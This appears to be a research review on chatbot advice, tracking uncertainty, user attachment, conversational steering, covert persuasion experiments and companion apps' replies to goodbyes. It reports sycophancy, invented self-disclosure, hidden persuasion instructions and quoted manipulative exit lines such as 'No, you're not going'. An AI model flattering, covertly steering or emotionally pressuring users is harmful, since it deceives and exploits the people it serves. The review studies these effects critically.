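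Suppose the chatbot gives the shop a 40% chance of success. If the user values a successful shop at 100 and a failed one at 0, opening it is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 on average. Opening is the better choice for a user who rates staying at the council at 30, but not for one who rates it at 60. Even if the chatbot is perfectly calibrated about the shop, it has no basis for being "65% sure" of its recommendation, because it doesn't know which of these users it is talking to. It would do better to give the 40% and ask how bad another two years at the council would be.

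A probability can also rest on strong or weak evidence. "40%, going by 900 similar shops" and "40%, but that's a hunch" give the same chance of success, but the hunch is a much better reason to find out more before resigning. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested this distinction too, and their models were considerably worse at describing the strength of the evidence than the size of the chance. People also confuse the two. In 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed processed meat as a cause of cancer. The classification concerned whether processed meat can cause cancer, but many people were alarmed because they thought it described how large the risk was.

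Testers can compute calibration error only for the factual part, since no later event can show that a user was wrong to value security. For the rest, they can ask the same question with and without a line such as "I'd rather be poor than bored". The added line may change the recommendation, but it should not change the estimate of the shop's chances. If the estimate rises, the chatbot is telling the user what they want to hear.

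### When to abstain, ask or refer

Hedging suits a chatbot that has useful evidence and can point to the doubtful part. In other cases, another reply is better:

| Situation | Better reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot would be guessing, and the user can easily look it up | Abstain and name a source | "I don't know this year's deadline. The council's grants page will have it." |
| The answer depends on something the user knows | Ask | "Could you go back to your job if the shop failed?" |
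| A mistake would be serious, and a professional can examine what the chatbot can't | Refer, and explain how urgent it is | "I can't judge a lump from a description. See your doctor this week." |

How sure a chatbot should be before it answers depends on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, and abstaining does neither, answering is worthwhile when the chance p of being right satisfies

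p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, as in Artificial Analysis's net score, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. If it does nine times as much harm, as it might with a drug dose, the threshold is 90%. A single guessing rate can't reflect this difference. A chatbot that is 40% sure of a film title may as well offer it with a hedge, because the user will probably recognise the right title and lose nothing if it is wrong.

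When one fact would settle the matter, asking for it is better than hedging. A chatbot that says "It might be risky to quit, depending on your savings" leaves the user to work out the rest, when it could ask about their savings. But too many questions are tiresome, and a user who wants a quick answer may prefer one that states its assumption, such as "If you have six months' savings, I'd try it."

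A chatbot shouldn't refer someone elsewhere instead of giving information it could give itself. It can also be unsure what is causing a problem and still be sure what the person should do. For example, it can't tell whether crushing chest pain is a heart attack, but it should tell the person, without hedging, to call an ambulance.

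## Responsiveness: feeling heard, and attachment over weeks

People may follow a chatbot's advice because it seems expert or because it seems to understand them. Psychologists who study close relationships call the second impression *perceived responsiveness*, the belief that someone understands you, values you and cares about your wellbeing. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) defines "feeling heard" similarly, as feeling understood, validated and valued. Validation here means treating someone's feelings as reasonable, which doesn't require agreeing with their plans.

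Several behaviours can create this impression, and a tester can record each of them:

| Behaviour | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Reflecting what the user said | "You're bored at work, but the salary covers the mortgage." | Replies that restate a detail correctly |
| Remembering | "Did you show your partner the figures on Tuesday?" | Right and wrong references to earlier conversations |
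| Disclosing | "Big changes make me nervous too." | Statements about the chatbot's own feelings or past |
| Replying at once | An answer within two seconds | Time between message and reply |
| Being always available | An answer at 3 a.m. | Outages and usage limits |

Researchers have studied these behaviours very unevenly. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, point out that companion chatbots are available at all hours and cost little or nothing, and that users don't worry about annoying them. But experiments that vary only availability or speed seem to be rare.

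To measure whether users felt heard, Kirk and colleagues had them rate three statements from 0 to 100: that they felt connected to the AI, that it was aware of what they were thinking or feeling, and that it really understood them. They measured attachment with a separate statement about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over. Separate measures are important because someone can feel understood by a chatbot without missing it.

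### Single conversations and the AI label

In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans. Outside raters found that the AI concentrated on emotional support and held back on practical suggestions. Such suggestions may do less to make people feel heard, so the reply that feels most understanding may contain the least advice, which is a drawback for someone who has to make a decision soon. According to USC Marshall, the researchers' business school, people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI.

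People's stated preferences can also differ from their reactions. *The AI empathy paradox*, a post on the psychologist Michael Inzlicht's website, describes four studies by Joshua Wenger and colleagues. Participants chose to receive an empathetic reply from a person rather than ChatGPT 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathetic and better at making them feel heard. However, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) cite mixed findings, with people finding social behaviour from AI unfulfilling or inappropriate in some studies and responding to it warmly in others.

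*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed experiment on labels. In it, 492 students in Germany spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers with a partner to questions that were either small talk or personal, such as what they valued most in a friendship. The partner's answers were in fact written in advance, either by real students or by PaLM 2, a Google model that the researchers had asked to play six fictional students. Participants then rated their closeness to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, each showing more overlap than the last.

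| What participants believed | Questions | Closeness, AI-written answers | Closeness, human-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | Small talk | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Partner was human | Personal | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Partner was AI | Personal | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

The last row is calculated from the published averages. With personal questions, people who believed they had a human partner felt closer to the AI than to the human. With small talk, they felt closer to the human, but the difference was not significant. Across human and AI authors, the AI label lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, though closeness still rose by about one point during the exchange.

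The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The averages fit that claim, but the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant (p = .155), so "only" is too strong.

Kleinert and colleagues think the AI did better on personal questions because it disclosed more. Its answers scored 38 on a count of words referring to the self, emotions and social life, against 32 for the students' answers, and people felt closer to partners who scored higher. This is a correlation across just 12 sets of answers, which probably differed in other ways, such as fluency. The AI's disclosures were also invented. A language model can make up as many memories as a conversation calls for, without the small risk a student takes in describing a treasured one. A product that did this would be deceiving users to make them feel close to it.

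The partner's words were the same in both groups, so they can't explain the label's effect. Participants wrote less when they thought they were talking to an AI (182 words against 198), perhaps because they were less motivated. People who use ChatGPT or Replika already know they are talking to a program, so the results with the AI label are the better guide to real products.

### Four weeks with a friendlier or more distant chatbot

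Closeness after 15 minutes may fade or grow into attachment. The best evidence on which happens is the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, which used a steering vector to set five levels of friendliness, or "relationship-seeking". At the high end, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences, disclosed more about itself over time and showed an interest in the user. At the low end, it was formal and impersonal. The trial therefore varied tone and responsiveness together.

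Before the trial, the researchers tested the steering with 297 people, who read or held conversations with the model steered at different strengths and rated them on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. Ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with the strength of the steering, while ratings of coherence showed no significant trend. The researchers dropped the two most extreme settings and kept five, numbered from −1 to +1, with 0 being the model's normal behaviour.

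They then recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race. The 1,996 who began the conversations talked to their assigned chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A random half discussed emotional and personal topics, and the rest debated UK policy. A random half also had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. In a parallel study, 1,506 others had a single session and answered a survey about a month later.

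This table compares the two friendlier settings with the two more distant ones, averaged over the month or measured at its end:

| Outcome | Difference, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
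| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first session, the friendlier chatbots scored 11 points higher on engagingness than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the friendlier chatbots and partly because they warmed to the distant ones. Comparing two chatbots in a single session will therefore probably overstate how much users prefer the friendlier one. Developers who train on users' immediate ratings face the same problem.

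Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, a steering strength of +0.5, and were lower at +1, where people may have found the shows of emotion excessive. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a 10-point scale. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year, and the median model from 2025 matched a steering strength of about 0.28. By this measure, ordinary chatbots were moving towards the level at which appeal and attachment peaked. The comparison relies on GPT-4.1's scores for single replies and includes no models from 2026.

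Attachment and enjoyment did not rise together. Participants' sadness at the end of each week rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with the friendlier chatbots, while their feeling of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people keep wanting something even as they enjoy it less. But most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so some of it may be ordinary sadness that something was ending. A longer trial could separate that sadness from growing attachment.

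The researchers also looked at individuals and found that 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less and miss it more over the month, which they counted as a sign of dependency. For every 23 people who had a friendlier chatbot instead of a distant one, about one more person showed this pattern. When friendly chatbots that discussed emotional topics were compared with distant ones that discussed policy, it was one more person for every 11. The classification depends only on whether each person's two ratings trended up or down, so it could include someone whose ratings barely moved.

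At the end, participants could spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately, and 44% chose to say goodbye. Goodbyes were most common after using a moderately friendly chatbot. But the rate for the friendlier settings combined did not differ significantly from the rate for the distant ones, so this behaviour only partly supports the survey answers.

Memory made little difference, although people noticed it. They rated chatbots with memory 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember them, and chatbots without it 33. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points, but had no detectable effect on how much people liked it or on their mental health. Summaries of earlier chats may be a crude form of memory, and a chatbot that brought up the right detail at the right moment might do better.

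### Loneliness and the benefits of company

Many people already use chatbots for company. In the survey that opened the trial, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Of these, 68% had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used products built for companionship. Online panels probably include a larger share of keen AI users than the general population does. If chatbots relieve loneliness even slightly, the total benefit could be large.

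There is evidence that chatbots can help lonely people, at least briefly. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which even short-term use reduced loneliness, and one that reported that chatbot use helped prevent suicide. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's mood after a conversation was 2.5 points better with a friendlier chatbot than with a distant one, although this advantage also shrank over the month. A brief improvement in mood still has value for a lonely person, even if a questionnaire four weeks later doesn't detect it.

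Lasting benefits have been harder to find. Using a friendlier chatbot for four weeks had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with others). The confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a tiny average effect. This is strong evidence about friendliness, but it is little help in judging whether having a chatbot is better than having none, because both groups had one. An average over the general population could also hide a benefit or harm to the loneliest people.

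The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. After a month, people who discussed emotional topics had marginally worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy. The emotional group did about as well as people who had talked to the chatbot only once, and the policy group did better than both. Talking about feelings may therefore have deprived people of a small benefit rather than harmed them. The comparison with single-session users is less secure, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the single session or the full month.

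Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, ran a trial of the same length in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Over the month, participants' loneliness fell very slightly on average, but they also saw other people a little less. Because every participant used a chatbot, either change could have come from holidays or the season.

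Participants with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those with text. The engaging voice was more expressive but reduced loneliness no more than the neutral one. These comparisons adjust for the time people spent with the chatbot, which makes them harder to interpret because voice itself made people spend longer (5.6 to 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text). Controlling for answer length in the flood-budget trial raises the same problem.

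The trial's best-known result is a correlation between using the chatbot for longer each day and finishing the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. Long use may have caused this, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for events during the trial, such as a break-up in week two. The link between trusting the chatbot and depending on it has the same weakness, since trust could lead to dependence or grow out of it. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to limit how long a randomly chosen group can use the chatbot.

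To test whether using a chatbot helps, a study needs a comparison group that doesn't use one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial was likely to detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

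The Replika users did report a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, though not after three. The chats may have encouraged them to see people, or may have left them wanting something the chatbot couldn't provide. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike were also more likely to think it had helped their relationships, but they scored no better on the social health questionnaire. People may therefore misjudge how a companion chatbot affects them.

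Replika was not especially habit-forming in this group. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of its users who answered a survey had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game players. But the participants had not sought out a companion, and people who do may respond differently. Hwang and colleagues studied 110 people who already had a companion chatbot, and gave them a plain chatbot to talk to once a week. By the third week, they saw it in much the same way as their own companion. Existing users may bring their attachment habits to a new chatbot, which trials of newcomers would miss.

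Instructions can also create attachment. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, asked 89 people to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others used AI as usual. Agreement with the statement "I feel attached" to the chatbot rose 33 percentage points more in the first group. This group also became more comfortable asking AI for help with stress and personal problems, which could benefit someone with nobody else to ask. But one suggested activity was trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot, so some participants may have reported attachment because the researchers seemed to expect it.

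### What dependence looks like in conversation

Surveys show how attached people feel, but not what they do with the chatbot. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, analysed 114 chat histories that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated. They excluded histories that were purely role-play, and several annotators marked each user message for 14 behaviours that earlier research had linked to emotional over-reliance. These are some of them:

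| Behaviour | Times it appeared | Chat histories, out of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing details of private life | 608 | 35 |
| Treating the chatbot as a real companion | 457 | 58 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 |
| Depending on it for comfort | 178 | 16 |
| Deferring to it on emotional matters | 87 | 13 |
| Distress when it fails to play its part | 42 | 8 |
| Claiming that it alone meets a need | 16 | 5 |
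| Saying there is no need to talk to others | 5 | 5 |

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the histories, but the two most common behaviours, which make up over 60% of the total, are not problems in themselves. One user counted as treating the chatbot as a companion after asking about its "life as a spy". Five histories contained 61% of all the messages the annotators marked.

In the more serious cases, the chatbot fails to meet a need or the user hands a decision over to it. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it replied by asking his name. He was angry that it hadn't listened. Another user repeatedly asked a character called Psychologist whether he should contact a woman he liked or carry on with his life. A third became frustrated when a chatbot kept blaming her emotional patterns for trouble with her boyfriend, but she still went on asking for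 its advice.

The annotators found harm connected to the chatbot in 12 of the histories, most often negative emotions and dependency. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that over-reliance caused the harm. Their categories overlap, with emotional dependence counted as a behaviour and dependency as a harm, so the two were bound to occur together fairly often. People who donate their chats may also differ from those who keep them private.

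A developer could use a language model to look for these behaviours, but should expect many false alarms. The best detector of emotional deference scored about 0.93 on a measure that combines the share of cases it catches with the share of its alarms that are right. One message in five was a real case in that test, compared with about one in 150 in the full set. If the detector caught 93% of cases and had the same false-alarm rate in both settings, only about a quarter of its alarms in the full set would be right. The true share may be higher, since the test deliberately included difficult examples. A single flagged message is therefore weak evidence, and it makes more sense to act on a pattern that lasts for weeks.

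### From attachment to judgement

None of these trials shows whether a responsive chatbot leads people to better or worse decisions. Kirk and colleagues come closest with their measure of reliance, but it averages responses to two different statements. One is about wishing to discuss problems or decisions with the AI between sessions, and the other is about having used its information or advice that week. Neither covers whether the advice was good. Reliance differed by only 2.7 points between friendlier and more distant chatbots, whereas discussing emotional topics instead of policy raised it by 8.6 points. The topic therefore mattered more than how the chatbot behaved, which is unsurprising because a conversation about sleep gives people more to act on than one about planning law.

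Better evidence may come from the same trial, in which participants also discussed with the chatbot moral dilemmas and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers have kept the analysis of these tasks for a separate paper. Kleinert and colleagues had planned to measure trust with a game played for real money, but nearly half of the participants handed over the maximum amount, which left too little variation to analyse.

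Friendliness could make a chatbot's advice better or worse. People felt slightly more comfortable telling the friendlier chatbots about themselves, which could improve the advice. But the tests described earlier showed that the steering that made the chatbot friendlier also made it more sycophantic. Users rated the friendly and distant versions as equally helpful. The two may have been equally helpful, or users may not have noticed that the friendly one agreed with them too easily.

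A responsive chatbot could also harm someone's judgement without giving bad advice. If the owner of the bike shop finds it easier to talk to the chatbot than to their partner, the partner may never get to mention that the baby is due during the shop's busiest months. The chatbot can't take the due date into account if nobody has told it.

Researchers could test for both kinds of harm by adding two measures to a month-long trial. In the first and last weeks, each participant would bring the chatbot a set of practical problems with known answers, such as which of two loans costs less. The chatbot would give scripted advice, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, in its usual friendly or distant manner. If over-reliance grew more over the month among users of the friendly version, attachment would be a likely reason. The researchers could also ask participants who else they had consulted about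 a real decision that month, and check whether users of the friendly version named fewer people.

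## Conversational guidance: questions, suggestions and steering

Suppose a user is thinking of quitting their job to open a bike shop. One chatbot asks, "Could you get your old job back?", and another offers to draft a resignation letter. Neither has recommended anything yet, but the two conversations will probably go in different directions. Researchers can record this kind of guidance more easily than warmth, because every question, instruction and goodbye appears in the transcript, but it is harder to find out whether the guidance helps people decide.

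### Coding a chatbot's moves

A tester can sort the ways a chatbot directs a conversation with a scheme like this:

| Move | What the chatbot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Asks for a fact or preference it needs | "How many months of mortgage payments have you saved?" |
| Leading question | Asks in a way that favours one answer | "Do you really want ten more years at the council?" |
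| Prompt to reflect | Asks the user to examine a reason or assumption | "What would make the shop fail by spring?" |
| Concrete instruction | Names an action to take | "Get quotes from two landlords this week." |
| Suggested next message | Offers words or a topic for the user to send | A button labelled "Write my business plan" |
| Closing that ends | Lets the user go | "Good luck with the landlord on Thursday." |
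| Closing that prolongs | Gives a departing user a reason to stay or return | "Before you go, there's one risk I haven't mentioned." |

The hardest distinction is between clarifying and leading questions. One rough test is whether the answer could change the advice. An answer about the user's savings could, but asking whether they want ten more years of boredom provides little information because nobody does.

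Coders also have to decide what counts as an instruction. Luettgau and colleagues had GPT-4o label each chatbot message as advice or something else, and both "You might want to try meditation" and a firm recommendation counted as advice. That works for counting suggestions, but testers who want to measure how directive a chatbot is should also record how strongly each suggestion is worded. *Questions* (2025) offers a finer taxonomy, based on Socratic questioning, for messages that prompt users to reflect.

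*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gives a model judge a list of "engagement hooks", such as cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence and open invitations to return. The list includes "We should talk about this next time", which a coaching chatbot might have good reason to say. Coders should therefore note whether the user wanted another session.

Two coders can agree often by chance when a move is rare. If each marks 10% of replies as leading questions at random, they will agree on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of replies. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

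kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.44. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 code their transcripts and a research assistant independently code a tenth of them. They dropped five codes with a kappa below 0.60.

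### The UK advice trial

Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether concrete instructions make people more likely to act on a chatbot's advice. In July 2025, participants broadly representative of UK adults each talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants in eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while those in a ninth discussed hobbies. Across the eight groups, the researchers varied whether the chatbot was told to give specific, actionable advice, whether its prompt emphasised safety, and whether it had access to personal information. A separate program blocked replies it classified as harmful, so the advice may have been safer than GPT-4o's usual output.

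At the follow-up a few weeks later, about 76% of participants in the advice groups reported that they had followed the advice, compared with 60% in the hobby group. Access to personal information raised the rate by about four percentage points. Neither actionable advice nor the safety prompt made a detectable difference.

This is weak evidence that concrete instructions don't matter, because asking the chatbot for actionable advice barely changed what it wrote. The instruction raised the researchers' measure of advice per message by about 0.02, while the advice groups and the hobby group differed by 0.52. A chatbot that gave no suggestions and only asked questions might have produced a very different result.

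The high figure for the hobby group also shows that a report of "following advice" can be weak evidence that the advice changed what someone did. The hobby chatbot gave about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange, so every group in the trial received some advice. Someone who already planned to go running could truthfully report following the chatbot's advice to run. The 16-point gap does not measure the share of people who acted because of the personal advice, since the advice groups heard more suggestions and so had more chances to follow at least one. Some participants may also have reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear.

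A stronger test would use one specific action, such as asking a manager for a meeting. The chatbot would recommend it to a random half of participants, and the researchers would later ask everyone whether they had done it.

Luettgau and colleagues were concerned that people followed high-stakes advice about as often as other advice. More than 60% of those given advice that a model judge rated as high-stakes reported following it. But the judge rated only the most prominent piece of advice in each conversation. If a chatbot suggested leaving a marriage and also getting more sleep, a participant who followed only the second suggestion could have been counted as following high-stakes advice.

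The advice brought no lasting gain in wellbeing over a chat about hobbies. Right afterwards, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about it. The difference had gone by the follow-up. People whose chatbot had personal information did slightly better than those whose chatbot had none, but no better than the hobby group. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

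Maier and colleagues measured the effect of advice on an actual decision. Participants had entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much to give to a malaria charity if they won. Before choosing, some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant and the rest received no advice. People rated the chatbot's advice well above the human advice for quality and trustworthiness, but average donations did not differ significantly: £25.80 with the chatbot's advice, £28.30 with a person's and £30.40 with none.

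The chatbot might still have influenced individuals. When it suggested an amount, it suggested about £37 on average, close to what people gave without advice, so even people who followed it closely would have changed the average little. The results are compatible with anything from a drop of about £10 to a rise of about £1 compared with no advice.

### Questions before an answer

Clarifying questions can improve advice, but they may also make people check it less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people, who each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Each decision had three fixed requirements. The chatbot first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences and followed their answers. For the rest, it picked those preferences at random. In both groups, one of the chatbot's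 three replies met every requirement and the other two each broke one.

In the smart lock task, for example, the chatbot might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves. It would then recommend a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive, although the user needed one within a week.

| Outcome | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
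| Accepted a sound reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the flaw when asking for changes | 38% | 30% (difference not significant) |
| Felt the chatbot understood their needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

The questions made people more willing to accept both sound and flawed replies, by similar amounts. Trust ratings did not change detectably, so a trust survey would not have revealed the effect.

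People who answered the chatbot's questions accepted 60% of replies when the flaw was in a part of the decision it had asked about, and 43% when the flaw was elsewhere. They also named the flaw less often in the first case (23% against 37%). People who received no questions accepted 39%, only slightly less than 43%, which suggests that most of the extra acceptance came from flaws in the parts the chatbot had asked about. Perhaps people felt that they had already settled those parts.

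Another possible explanation is that people accepted the flawed parts because they liked them. The parts that the chatbot had asked about matched the user's preferences, while the other part matched them only by luck. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two explanations. To separate them, a further group could answer the questions and then receive a reply that ignored their answers, though this would probably annoy them.

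The trial also can't show that clarifying questions make decisions worse overall, because the researchers fixed the number of flawed replies. A real chatbot that asks about a deadline may be less likely to overlook it. And the participants didn't have to use the lock they chose.

### Questions about an answer

A chatbot can also ask the user to examine a claim. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people judged whether statements were logically valid. An AI system gave some of them an explanation and gave others the same kind of help as a question. In an invented example, a shop owner argues that the best bike shops in town sponsor races, so sponsoring a race would make theirs one of the best. The AI system could explain that sponsorship may be a result of success, or it could ask, "If successful shops sponsor races, does sponsoring a race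 make a shop successful?"

In MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, people who received questions were better at spotting flawed statements than those who received explanations or no help. The questions also made them want more information before making up their minds. This seems to be the opposite of what happened with clarifying questions, plausibly because a question about users' preferences suggests that the chatbot is doing the thinking, while a question about an argument leaves the thinking to them.

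However, questions could improve performance on flawed statements by making people suspicious of everything, so a tester should check whether people reject valid statements more often too. Logic exercises are also a favourable case for questioning, because all the information needed is on the page. A prompt to reflect won't help someone who lacks a necessary fact, such as what a shop lease costs.

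### Coaching, and whether to direct or ask

Coaching chatbots usually mix questions and instructions. Flourish, a wellbeing app for students, asks about the user's mood, holds a conversation, and then recommends an activity such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested it on 486 undergraduates at three US institutions. For six weeks, half the students, chosen at random, had the app and instructions to use it at least twice a week, while the others waited for access.

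By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 standard deviations. They also did slightly better over time on loneliness, belonging and resilience. The app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, stress or confidence in their studies. Several of the positive results only just reached significance. Because the comparison group received nothing, some of the benefit may have come from the attention or from expecting to feel better. The first two authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and holds shares.

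The trial measured wellbeing, not whether students made better decisions or got better at reaching their own goals. It also tested the app as a whole, so it can't show whether the questions or the recommended activities produced the benefit.

There seem to be no trials comparing how directive and open guidance affect the quality of people's decisions. In principle, which works better depends on whether the chatbot or the user has the relevant knowledge, and many decisions call for both. A chatbot could tell the owner of the bike shop to have a solicitor read the lease, then ask how long they could bear to lose money.

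It also matters whether the user wants to make a good decision today or learn to decide better in future. A trial could give people two shop leases to compare. The chatbot would tell some people which was cheaper and ask others what each would cost over three years. Everyone would then compare a new pair without the chatbot. People given the answer might choose better on the first pair but worse on the second. The chatbot should also make mistakes with a random share of participants, to test whether those it questioned were better at catching them.

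### Steering towards someone else's ends

A chatbot can also guide a conversation for the benefit of the company that runs it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and had 3,160 US voters use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they gave the chatbot a hidden instruction to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

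| Persuasion | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks, covert | 0.034 | 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) |
| One conversation, open | 0.36 | 21 percentage points (17 to 25) |

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. This explains only part of the gap between covert and open persuasion, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people whom the covert arguments reached. Those arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The timing also favoured open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately and did not test whether it lasted.

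These results are less reassuring about personal advice, where the user brings up the subject. For example, someone may ask a bank's chatbot about a business loan, and the bank has an interest in the answer. In another experiment on the same platform, which comes closer to this situation, researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it favourably or to weigh its pros and cons. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert campaign, and three weeks later the shift was 0.101.

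Users were slightly aware of the covert campaign. On five-point scales, their ratings of how much the chatbot tried to persuade them were about 0.13 points higher, and their ratings of how much they wanted to keep using it were 0.14 points lower. Their trust in it and the number of messages they sent did not change detectably.

The trial also provides some evidence on suggested topics. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to the covert chatbot had encountered its arguments. The researchers then added an economics story to a daily news digest and put conversation starters about money on the home page. Three weeks later, 60% had encountered the arguments. The trial had no comparison group without the suggestions, but Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching 60% would otherwise have taken another 11 weeks. A company could therefore steer users by choosing which subjects to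 suggest, even if users can ignore the suggestions.

The digest is also the closest example here of a chatbot that starts conversations. Trials of how unprompted messages affect people's decisions seem to be lacking. Such trials would need to vary the timing as well as the content, since a message about quitting a job could have more influence after a bad day at work.

### When the user says goodbye

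Companion apps earn more when people stay longer, which gives their developers a reason to make leaving difficult. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that ended every turn with another question. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps.

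Emotional pressure appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, never used it, and including Flourish lowers the average to 31%. The researcher De Freitas advises Flourish's maker and holds shares in it, so an independent audit would be welcome.

The researchers sorted the replies into six tactics and tested five on 1,161 adults, who sent a goodbye after 15 minutes with a chatbot. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The plain goodbye was worded differently in the two experiments.

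| Reply to the goodbye | Time people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Curiosity: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
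| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, was rare. All five tactics that the researchers tested kept people chatting longer, though the longest average delay was under two minutes. The curiosity line made people want to know what the chatbot would tell them, while the other lines made some people angry enough to reply. Many replied out of politeness. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters said again that they were leaving.

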